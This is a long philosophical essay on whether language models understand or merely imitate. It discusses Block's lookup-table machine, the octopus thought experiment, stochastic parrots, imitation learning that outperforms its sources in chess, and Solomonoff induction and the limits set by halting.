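The philosopher Ned Block based an argument on such a list in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool and might also unfairly reject an intelligent machine with an odd style. He therefore considered a stricter definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

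He then described a machine that meets this definition. There are only finitely many sequences of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A very large team of programmers collects the ones in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

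The replies are always sensible, but Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. Anyone who discovers the trick stops admiring Jones's chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. An intelligent system could still work very differently from people, as Martians might, as long as it wasn't looking up its answers.

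One can resist this conclusion by denying that the machine behaves as an intelligent person would. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had already considered one possible difference in behaviour. The recordings eventually run out, so the programmers need to know the length of the test in advance. He replied that people can't talk forever either.

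The more common objection concerns the machine's size. Block himself offered a rough figure of 10^1500 conversations, assuming 100 sentences in an hour and 10^15 meaningful sentences to choose from each time. Even a very short exchange is far too much to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, is

50,000^100 ≈ (10^4.7)^100 = 10^470

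Most of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens make sense at each point, 10^100 sequences remain. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so that is about 10^20 sequences for every atom. Block also described a version that stores only one reply to each remark, so only the questioner's tokens multiply the number of entries. But if the questioner types 100 tokens, with ten options for each, the total is again 10^100.

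Real language models are tiny by comparison. Gilestro gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, or 1.1 × 10^12 bits. A sequence of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits, so a table the size of the model would hold about 700 million of them. A model this small can't be relying on a table of conversations to reply sensibly to most of what people might type. Gilestro acknowledges that it can still memorise particular passages and test questions.

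Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents had offered a definition of intelligence, and a single possible counterexample refutes a definition. He was right about this, so sensible replies do not by themselves amount to intelligence. But the example gives no reason to think that any system small enough to build works this way. Someone who holds that a good predictor of limited size must understand can accept Block's argument, because his machine has no limit on its size.

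The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities. Block answered that anyone who adds this requirement to the definition of intelligence has conceded that the inner process matters. That concession seems harmless to defenders of language models, who can then look for a better process inside the model.

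Ruling out a complete table does not show that a model understands. We can infer from the size calculation that a compact system must compute many of its answers, but not how it computes them. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza, which answered a remark containing "father" with a stock question about the speaker's father. BERT's use of the word "not" was a similar trick.

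Block's paper also has an example that doesn't need a giant table, in which a computer simulates all your neurons and types whatever you would have typed. He offers it as a more feasible version of a machine that simulates all your particles, which he thinks would not be intelligent because it would only be computing their paths. Many people will disagree with him about this example. A complete simulation of your neurons would include whatever model of the world your brain contains and would use it to answer new questions, so it would have functional understanding. To deny that it understands in any sense, you would need something like Searle's view that the biology of the brain matters.

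### An octopus on the telegraph line

Searle and Block both assume an imitator that succeeds. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe one that eventually fails. Two English speakers, each alone on an island, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands listens in. It is good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place.

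The deception works for small talk. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it may get away with "Cool idea, great job!" because the islander will read meaning into the reply. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that many student essays succeed in the same way. Finally, the islander reports an attack by an angry bear and asks what to do with some sticks, and the octopus has no useful advice.

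Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a learner that receives only form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, because it receives only one side of this relation. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text paired with something else, such as pictures of the things described.

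One reply is that much of meaning lies in the relations among words, a view Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Someone can know what a perpetual motion machine is, although none exist, because they know how the idea relates to energy, friction and work. It is difficult to decide how much this proves. In the newsletter Nonzero, the writer argued that language models represent the meanings of words by their positions in a kind of map, and that this undermines Searle's argument. A reader objected that calling it a map of meaning was just a label.

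Suppose a text gives the distances between all the towns in a country. A reader who has never been there could use them to draw an accurate map of the towns' relative positions. But the distances don't determine which way up the map goes or whether it should be flipped over, and they don't connect the dot for Lyon to an actual place. If the reader then visited and recognised three towns that weren't in a straight line, they could orient the map and match every other dot to a place. Similarly, a learner could get a great deal of structure from the relations in text alone, and then need only a few links to the world to ground much of it.

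The other reply is that text contains information about the world, as ordinary writing about sheep does. The octopus had heard only two people's conversations, which presumably included little about bears. Language models are trained on survival guides and on writing about coconuts, levers and rope. Gilestro also cites evidence that models trained on text represent the latitude and longitude of cities, though they were never shown a map. The octopus may therefore have failed because it lacked relevant text, rather than because of a limit on what can be learned from text.

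The argument's prediction about what systems trained on text could do now looks wrong. Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got no usable advice. Today's assistants can give sensible advice about both the bear and the catapult. This is an imperfect test, partly because both examples are now in the training text and partly because assistants have been through post-training. But assistants can handle far too wide a range of questions for those two examples to explain their ability. The claim about grounding holds up better, since good advice about bears doesn't establish that the word "bear" refers to bears when the model uses it.

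In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of it concerns the environmental impact of large models and the biases they absorb from their training text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They warned that people would find meaning in fluent text even when it had none. That warning is still sound, as the islander's reaction to the octopus suggests.

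The description of the model as a parrot is harder to assess. If "meaning" requires an intention to communicate, a system trained only to predict text may well lack it, but we could infer little from that about what the system can do. If the claim is that the model doesn't represent what the text is about, researchers can check by looking inside the model. Gilestro thinks the parrot is a reasonable description of BERT and GPT-2 but has fit the evidence less and less over time.

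Bender still makes this argument. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In a March 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, Bender argued that language models don't really understand.

### What the builders know

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) rejects the premise that nobody knows how language models work, which some people use to argue that the models might understand. The paper argues that people designed and built these networks, so they know the structure, the purpose, and the mathematical function that the networks are trained to approximate. Every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, sometimes behaves in ways that nobody can predict, but experts can still understand it. Guest and colleagues ask why someone who understands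 one unit of a network should not understand thousands of them. They think that calling networks black boxes helps companies sell AI by making it seem mysterious. They also hold that neural networks can provide only correlations.

Ignorance about a mechanism is not evidence that it understands anything. But people can know a network's purpose and its parts without knowing which method it uses. For example, the builders of a network trained on Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors would know that its task is to predict the list, and what arithmetic each unit performs. They may still not know whether it divides by one prime after another or has memorised the 210 lines. They would need to know this to predict what it will do with three-digit primes.

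A small example shows why understanding one unit is not enough. A simple unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold. Suppose we want it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. With weights a and b and threshold t, this requires

a > t, b > t, 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t

The first two conditions give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. So no single unit can compute this function. Three units can compute it easily if the first switches on when at least one input is 1, the second when both are, and the third when the first is on and the second is off. The group's behavior depends on how the units are connected and on their weights. In a language model, an automatic procedure has set billions of these weights.

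*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who describe the same gap. They know that each unit does simple arithmetic, but not why the arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. Guest and colleagues might reply that this is only a lack of detail, as with a pendulum whose equations we know but whose swings we can't predict. But the missing detail matters more for a network. Unlike a pendulum's equations, the arithmetic leaves us unsure whether the network is factoring a number or looking up the answer, and we need to know that to judge the claim that it merely imitates.

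### A charge that no performance could answer

Gilestro thinks that many people who call a performance "mere mimicry" have decided in advance that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent. When it does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, they reclassify it as imitation and keep their belief.

Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that printers did not believe an African woman could have written them. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and certified that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson nevertheless wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but could not produce a poet. Gilestro asks what poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing the form of the mistake, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no counterpart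 in arguments about software.

To tell reasonable doubt from this kind of denial, he asks sceptics to say what would persuade them. The answer has to be a test that someone could actually run, they have to accept the same test for people and animals, and they have to choose it before the results come in. He supports this with a point about probability. Let E be the hidden ingredient that supposedly separates real intelligence from mimicry, and let D be everything we could observe about a system's behaviour and its inner workings. Then

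P(E | D) / P(not E | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)]

If E makes no difference to anything we could observe, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the evidence leaves the odds on E unchanged. Someone who starts at 1% will still be at 1% however well the system does.

Searle's argument fits this description best, although Gilestro doesn't include it among his examples of the trap. Gilestro says that objections to the Turing test, including Searle's, still allow a good performance to count as some evidence. Searle does say that we would rightly credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind, but only until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. After that, no performance would count as evidence of one. Searle also gives no way to detect the causal powers he thinks brains have and programs lack. Still, his conclusion rests on an argument about what programs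 are, and the lack of a test does not reveal a mistake in that argument. Gilestro's paper is about functional intelligence and sets consciousness aside, so he and Searle may both be right about their own subjects.

Block avoids the trap. No conversation could show that his machine is intelligent, but opening it up would show that it works by looking up its replies. He applies the same standard to people, as his example of Jones shows, and he proposed it decades before large language models existed, so it was not devised to exclude them. A charge that no performance could refute can therefore be reasonable, provided that other evidence could refute it. Gilestro agrees that inner workings should count as evidence.

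Bender and Koller also offered a test, because they predicted that the octopus would fail when the bear appeared. Anyone who takes that failure as evidence against understanding should take success as at least some evidence for it. Gilestro's criticism applies to sceptics who instead dismiss success because the system learned only from form, but not to those who say which connection to the world is missing and how to tell whether a system has it. Gilestro treats the lack of grounding as a serious objection that the evidence has not settled.

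Guest and colleagues are mainly making a claim about what people know about networks, not claiming that networks only mimic. The criticism would apply to someone who went further and said that a network can't understand because we know how it was made. Gilestro asks us to imagine finding the same language model on an alien probe, with no record of its training. Many people would probably be more willing to call it intelligent. He accepts that a system's origins are evidence about it, but thinks they should count for less as we learn more about how it works.

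Gilestro's argument also tells us little about what prediction alone can do, because his strongest claims are about complete systems with tools, memory and instructions, and he says that very few of these claims apply to base models. People who believe models understand also need to meet the standard he sets for sceptics, by saying which failures would change their minds. In the register exercise, one such failure would be answering 14 for the original program and still answering 14 when "adds 4" becomes "subtracts 1".

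## The convincing essay, and the claim that imitation can be as useful as understanding

A person who has read a few textbooks can write a convincing essay about computing without understanding it. They know that "algorithm" goes with "efficient" and "memory" with "allocation", and that such essays usually mention Alan Turing near the beginning. A program that has learned to predict text may be in the same position, though trained on far more text. If so, it would produce what an expert would write without understanding the subject as the expert does.

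People draw two conclusions from this comparison with an essay written without understanding. The sceptical conclusion is that convincing output does not show understanding, and the practical one is that understanding may be unnecessary if the output serves its purpose. A sceptic will therefore want to question the essay's author, while someone who accepts the practical conclusion will only ask whether the essay is good enough for its purpose.

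They also need different evidence. One empty essay that fools its readers shows that fooling them doesn't take understanding. For the usefulness claim, the essay has to be useful, and that depends on who is using it. A student who wants a grade only needs the essay to convince the marker, but someone using it to repair a computer needs it to be right.

### Students who know which words go together

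In *Better Babblers*, Hanson (2017) describes students who write essays of this kind. He treats knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate. A writer, like a language model, picks each word to fit the ones before it. The same analysis applies on a larger scale, such as to what kind of second chapter should follow a given kind of first chapter. Anyone with a large collection of text can count which words tend to occur in pairs, which Hanson calls a low-order correlation. Longer combinations require statistical models and much more data. In his view, an important part of human knowledge consists of "deep" structures, which produce very high-order correlations that nobody can reduce to simple ones.

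In eighteen years as a professor, Hanson usually tried to teach a deep structure of concepts, but he found that the median student mostly learned low-order correlations, such as which words to use, which ones go together, and which combinations sound favourable. Students can get through much of their coursework this way, but most usually get an exam question wrong when the correct answer differs from the one the familiar associations suggest.

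For example, an examiner might ask what happens to the supply of flats in a city where they rent for about $1,000 a month and a new law forbids landlords to charge more than $3,000. The limit is three times what landlords charge, so it should make almost no difference. A student who has learned only the words will predict a shortage, because economics textbooks often mention "rent control" and "shortage" together. If the limit were $500, a student who understood the economics would also predict a shortage, and the examiner couldn't tell the two students apart.

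Hanson calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling". He hears it in polite conversation, in inspirational TED talks, and when public intellectuals discuss quantum mechanics. It isn't meaningless, and it can comfort or entertain, but an ignorant audience tends to overestimate the understanding behind it. He predicted that machines would get better at babbling and that schools would have to work harder to stop students from using them for essays, as happened a few years later.

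Hanson's evidence about students is one teacher's impression, without numbers, though many teachers would recognise it. It is also weaker evidence against prediction than it may appear, because on his own account deep knowledge shows up in text as very high-order correlations. A predictor that also captured those would answer the question about rents correctly, so babbling is a fault of predictors that capture only the easy ones.

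In *I Now Have a Problem Assigning Take-Home Short-Answer Questions*, the economist Brad DeLong describes asking an online writing program for three short texts on Malthusian economies. In Thomas Malthus's theory, "positive checks" such as famine limit population by raising the death rate, and "preventive checks" such as late marriage limit it by lowering the birth rate. Under exam conditions, DeLong would probably have concluded that each answer came from a mind with a B-level understanding of the subject.

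He corrected something in each answer. One described fertility as exceeding mortality, but the two balance in such an economy. Another described the economy as relying on exploitation, but he thinks it creates strong pressures that produce exploitation. The third equated the positive check with the death rate and the preventative check with the birth rate, which he calls "just wrong".

That last mistake is the most revealing, because the essay pairs each check with the correct rate but confuses a cause with the quantity it changes, as someone might who had learned little more than which words go together. Students make the same mistake. DeLong had also given the program a list of keywords that included both checks as well as "fertility" and "exploitation", so some of the expert vocabulary came from him.

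DeLong gave the program's three answers a B, but he is sure that there was no mind behind them, only "a bag of words" and some numbers recording correlations. He could not have concluded this from the grade, which suggested the opposite. The grade did show that his question could not distinguish a B student from the program. He suggests that people attribute minds too readily, as they once did to lightning, and that a reader constructs much of the author's mind from marks on a page. He also wonders how much of our own thinking is a bag of correlated words. One of his readers saw no understanding in the answers at all, and remarked that the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article would have done just as well.

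### Competence without comprehension

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In 1936 Turing broke this work into steps so simple that a machine could carry out each one without understanding what a number is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this sort of ability "competence without comprehension" and saw it in natural selection as well, which produced wings without any understanding of aerodynamics. Mitchell and Krakauer use his phrase when they ask what language models might achieve.

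Calculators are among the best examples for anyone who thinks that understanding is unnecessary. Nobody who wants to multiply 4,817 by 236 cares whether the calculator understands multiplication. It gives 1,136,812, and it would be just as reliable with two other numbers of that size.

But the calculator is reliable because its designers understood arithmetic and chose a method that works for every pair of numbers the machine can hold. Natural selection had no designer and relied instead on an enormous amount of testing, in which most of the failures died. The writer of the empty essay has neither a designer's understanding nor that kind of testing. A language model has had something like the testing, because training corrected its predictions over trillions of tokens. Those corrections rewarded it for predicting what people had written, which is often but not always true.

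The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport makes a different argument in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026). He holds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. On his reading, Turing proposed his test to replace the question of whether machines think. A judge in the test sees only what the system writes, and we judge one another the same way, without inspecting anyone's neurons. Rapaport compares this to a televised cooking contest. The winner is whoever made the dish those judges preferred, and there is no independent standard of good cooking to check them against. How the system produces its output would matter only if the output failed to satisfy the judge.

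This is a good argument about how people will behave. If millions of them treat a program as an intelligent adviser, there will be social consequences whether or not it understands anything. But Rapaport insists that this doesn't make the advice good. He once searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and its AI summary described an actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was rather impressed until he checked and found that the summary had combined two men with the same name.

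Rapaport therefore distinguishes two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has an ordinary conversation and notices no difference from talking to a person, while an incredulous judge is an expert who tries to find one. Dennett called the first approach "friendly conversation" and the second "aggressive probing". Reading an essay is closer to friendly conversation, because the reader can't interrupt. Turing pointed to a remedy, the oral examination, which he said people use to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imagined example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the author replies that it wouldn't scan.

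A good reply to the examiner isn't conclusive either. Rapaport describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns when translating a text about Vera T. Sós. It answered that Vera is a woman's name. This is a sensible reason, but it may have been the most likely thing to say next rather than an account of how ChatGPT produced the translation. People also give plausible reasons for actions that had other causes.

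Rapaport expects that people may come to trust language models much as they came to trust Wikipedia. At first, they worried because anyone could edit it. Then readers who knew particular subjects found the articles generally sound, and others relied on their judgment. If he is right, people who know nothing about a subject can safely use a text on it, as long as enough knowledgeable readers have checked similar texts from the same source.

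### Predictors that beat the people they copy

The usefulness claim would be rather modest if an imitator could never do better than its sources. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out five ways in which it could. The simplest is that combining people's answers removes some of their errors. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10, and that two people say 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, or 10 on average, but the average of their answers is 11, with a squared error of only 1. In general,

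average squared error = squared error of the average answer + spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, here 9. Since the spread is never negative, the average answer is never worse than people's typical performance. It can be worse than the best person's. If the two had said 10 and 14, the average would have been 12, and anyone would have done better to ask the first person.

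Another advantage is that people tend to write about what they know. A predictor will answer a question about water like a hydrologist and a question about beetles like an entomologist, so it can sound like a specialist in everything. Unfortunately, it will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as if they were facts.

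A predictor can also combine what different people know. In Cunningham's model, the answer to every question is a sum of the same hidden quantities, with some of the signs reversed. Call the quantities x, y and z, and suppose that Ann and Bob have each learned two answers:

Ann: x + y + z = 15 and x − y + z = 9

Bob: x + y + z = 15 and x + y − z = 11

Ann can subtract one equation from the other to find that y is 3, and Bob can do the same to find that z is 2. Neither can work out x − y − z. A predictor that learns from the writings of both can find that x is 10, and therefore that x − y − z is 5.

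The remaining ways depend on a predictor finding patterns that people have missed or can't put into words. A model trained on astronomical records might find a pattern that astronomers had missed, as with Brahe's measurements of Mars. Cunningham thinks the model would still answer a direct question about Venus as an astronomer would, and would use the better pattern only when completing a record of where somebody observed the planet. People can recognise persuasive writing without being able to produce it. A model that had learned to predict their judgements could search for a text they would find more persuasive than any they could write.

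These arguments defend training by imitation better than they defend doing without understanding. Averaging 8 and 14 requires no insight into the question. But a predictor that gets the answer 5 has worked out the three hidden quantities, or something equivalent to them, and applied them to a question that nobody had answered. It meets the functional standard of understanding for this tiny subject, and does so better than Ann or Bob. A comment under the LessWrong post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* makes the bolder claim that an idealised predictor might outperform people in some games even though people have richer beliefs about the world.

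In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of combining many people's choices in chess. They trained three small language models on written records of games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They selected the games from about a billion played on the website Lichess in 2023. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

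The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses among a model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each move at random with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

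A small example shows why temperature matters. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but in endgames chooses at random among the best move and three others, and another player does the opposite. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player finds the best move 62.5% of the time. A model that perfectly predicts their combined moves gives the best move a probability of 0.625 in every position, and each of the others 0.125. If a program samples from those probabilities (a temperature of 1), it plays no better than either player. If it always takes the most likely move (a temperature of 0), it plays perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, sampling at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best player.

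Choosing the most likely move is like taking a vote among players, and it works only when their mistakes differ. If six in ten players make the same mistake, the vote selects that mistake every time. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained so little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 often plays like someone rated 1500 who makes extra, scattered mistakes, while a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a careless player rated 2000 in the same way. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. That fits their explanation, but they compared only three collections of games, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

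The improvement came largely from a minority of positions. In 100 games by the model with the lowest limit, reducing the temperature to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. We would expect this pattern if the vote mainly prevents blunders. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors", and deny that it shows a model finding solutions no human expert could devise.

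So an imitator can be more useful than anyone it imitates, at least in chess and when its sources make different mistakes. But the experiment doesn't establish that it can do this without understanding chess. After about fifteen moves almost every game is new, so a model can't play well just by copying whole games. It has to choose a sensible move using only the list of earlier moves, without seeing the board, so it presumably keeps track of the pieces internally.

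### Whose understanding it is

None of the chess players understood the game very well, but they all understood some of it. If they had all chosen moves at random, the vote would have been worthless. Critics of the usefulness claim can make the same point about essays. A person who writes convincingly about computing without understanding it is repeating ideas worked out by people who did understand it. If the library contained only essays by students who had learned the words without understanding them, the next student could learn only the words from it.

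Cunningham's model includes a version of this objection. Suppose Ann and Bob stop reporting only what they have seen and start writing down guesses about everything else. A predictor trained on the result would probably learn an average of their beliefs, and would do worse than Ann or Bob on the questions each had investigated. He concludes that language models work as well as they do only because people mostly write about what they know. Many empty essays, including any the models wrote, would make that less true.

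Defenders can reply that dependence on others is normal. Most programmers sort lists with a routine somebody else wrote, and many would struggle to write a fast one. We don't think less of a doctor for prescribing penicillin without having discovered it. The objection is more serious where nobody understands the subject, because the imitator has no expert's answer to reproduce. Even then, it applies only to predictors trained on what people write. Weather models, for example, learn largely from measurements, whose accuracy doesn't depend on what anybody thinks.

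It also matters how the user will find out that something is wrong. Rapaport reproduces a January 2024 email from a man who had asked ChatGPT for anagrams of "threads". It offered "struther", which isn't a word, has eight letters instead of seven, and contains a "u". When he pointed this out, it apologised and offered "struther" again. Yet he thought that if someone asked it for a six-page paper on the origins of the Russian Revolution, it would be hard to tell that a human hadn't written it. Language models have improved a great deal since then. Still, anyone can check an anagram by counting letters, while finding the mistakes in the paper takes some knowledge of Russian history, which the people most likely to need the paper are the least likely to have.

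### An essay on sorting, and five numbers

Suppose the essay about computing is about sorting. It explains that bubble sort goes through a list from left to right, compares each item with the next one, and swaps them if the larger one is on the left. Bubble sort repeats this until it completes a pass without a swap. The essay adds that the method is easy to understand but slow on long lists, and that quicksort is usually much faster. All of this is correct, but it also appears in hundreds of textbooks, so it is weak evidence about what the author understands.

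Now the examiner makes one change to the program, which now compares each item with the one two places to its right instead of with its neighbour. What does the program do to the list 5, 2, 4, 1, 3?

Someone who has learned which words go together will answer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, because that is how examples of sorting end. To get the right answer, one has to follow the program:

| Comparison | List afterwards |
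|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 1st and 3rd places: 5 and 4, swap | 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 |
| 2nd and 4th places: 2 and 1, swap | 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 |
| 3rd and 5th places: 5 and 3, swap | 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 |
| 1st and 3rd places again: 4 and 3, swap | 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 |

No later comparison leads to a swap, so the program stops with the list still out of order. This is a question of Hanson's kind, since the answer suggested by association is wrong. It is also a fairly severe one, because the altered program sorts a list only when 1, 3 and 5 start in the odd-numbered places. They do so in 12 of the 120 possible orders, so a student who always answers "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" will be right one time in ten.

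A correct trace goes well beyond the essay but, as with the register exercise, it doesn't require understanding why the program gives that result. The program gives that result because every swap moves a number two places, so a number that starts in an even-numbered place can never reach an odd-numbered one. An author who sees this can say at once that the altered program will fail on most lists, however many passes it makes. They may also see that comparing neighbours afterwards would finish sorting the list. Present-day language models can answer both parts of this question, but finding out how far that ability extends to less familiar changes takes systematic testing.

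The author could also run the program and copy its output into the essay. The computer would print 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 without comprehending anything. For a reader who only wants the result, this is as good as understanding the program, and arguably better, since people make mistakes when they trace programs by hand.

Finally, suppose the essay must include a new sorting program for a purpose no textbook covers. A reader can no longer judge the author's success by the prose alone, because the program must also sort lists correctly. If it does, its users have little reason to care how the author came up with it. But they can test only some of the possible lists. A program that discards repeated numbers will pass every test in which all the numbers differ, and then delete a customer from a list of payments because two people each owe $40. To catch this fault beforehand, someone has to think of testing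 a list with a repeated number, though that person need not be the program's author.

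## A mathematically ideal predictor and questions no program can answer

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, described an idealised predictor now called Solomonoff induction. It starts without knowledge of any subject and weighs every program that could have produced the data. There is a proof that no other program can do much better than it on any sequence.

### A weighted vote among programs

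A mixture of programs predicts a stream of 0s and 1s. Each program reads the stream so far and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so every extra bit halves the weight. The mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. After each symbol, the mixture multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

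Suppose there were only three programs. One always predicts 1, another expects 1 and 0 to alternate, starting with 1, and a third, one bit shorter than the others, treats every symbol as the toss of a fair coin. If the stream begins 1, 1, 1, the weights change as follows:

| Stream so far | Always 1 | Alternating | Fair coin | Mixture's probability that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
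| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |

The mixture gave the three 1s a combined probability of 3/4 × 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/16, so its total loss was log₂(16/5), or about 1.7 bits. The program that always predicts 1 had a total loss of 0. Because that program started with a weight of 1/4, the mixture's total loss can never exceed the program's by more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however long the stream continues.

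To see why, let M(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x. It is a sum with one term for each program, namely the program's starting weight times the probability that the program gives to x. If a rival program Q has a starting weight of c, one of those terms is cQ(x). No term is negative, so

M(x) ≥ cQ(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + log₂(1/c)

The probability a predictor assigns to a sequence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each symbol in turn, so its total log loss is the negative logarithm of the sequence's probability. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most log₂(1/c) bits. Sterkenburg proves this in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) for every finite sequence, whether or not a program could have generated it.

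A rival with a 1,000-bit description, or about two lines of code, starts with a weight c of 2^−1000. That weight has 301 zeros after the decimal point, but log₂(1/c) is only 1,000. The mixture's average loss is therefore at most 0.001 bits per symbol worse than the rival's after a million symbols, and at most a millionth of a bit worse after a billion. The guarantee is much weaker for large rivals. If the rival were a language model that takes up a trillion bits, the mixture might still be a full bit per symbol worse after a trillion symbols, and tossing a coin would give as good a guarantee.

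*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar limit on mistakes. If an N-bit program generates the stream without randomness, and the mixture always guesses the more probable symbol, the mixture makes fewer than N errors in total. Among programs that generate a stream without randomness, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because at least half of it was on the wrong symbol. After k errors, at most 2^−k of the original weight survives. The program that generates the stream keeps its weight of 2^−N, and longer programs that produce the same stream also survive, so k must be less than N.

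The rival in the proof can be any program, including one that understands its subject perfectly in the functional sense. Measured by log loss, the mixture is as useful as that understanding, apart from a fixed amount of extra loss. But this supports imitation less than it seems to, because the mixture includes the rival and relies mainly on the programs that have predicted well so far.

### Why no computer can run it

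Suppose a computer could run a predictor with this guarantee. Someone could then write a program that calculates the predictor's probabilities at each step and outputs whichever symbol has a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor would lose at least one bit on every symbol, while a second predictor that runs the same program would lose nothing. The gap between their losses would grow without limit, which contradicts the guarantee. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against another proposal for a universal method of learning from experience.

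In practice, a computer would get stuck on programs that run for ever without producing their next symbol. Turing proved that no program can recognise all of these. If one could, someone could use it to build a program that reads the text of any program, works out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop.

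A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this.

### A box with a red and a green light

Suppose explorers find a box that takes any program and shows a green light if the program will eventually stop and a red light if it won't. The box has never been wrong, and some of the explorers begin to think it is a halting oracle. Every hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture is a program, and no program can produce a halting oracle's answers, so none of them describes such a box. It seems that the ideal predictor could never conclude that the box is a halting oracle, even though the explorers find that conclusion quite natural.

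In his 2008 post *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined something similar, a light in the sky that flashes on or off to reveal whether programs halt. He argued that nobody could tell from looking at the light that its answers were true. People would have to have been built to trust it, and it would have to happen to be right. The explorers can check a green light by running the program until it stops. They can't confirm a red light this way, because a program that has run for a million years may still stop the next day. A box that ran each program for an enormous time and showed red if it hadn't stopped would pass the same checks.

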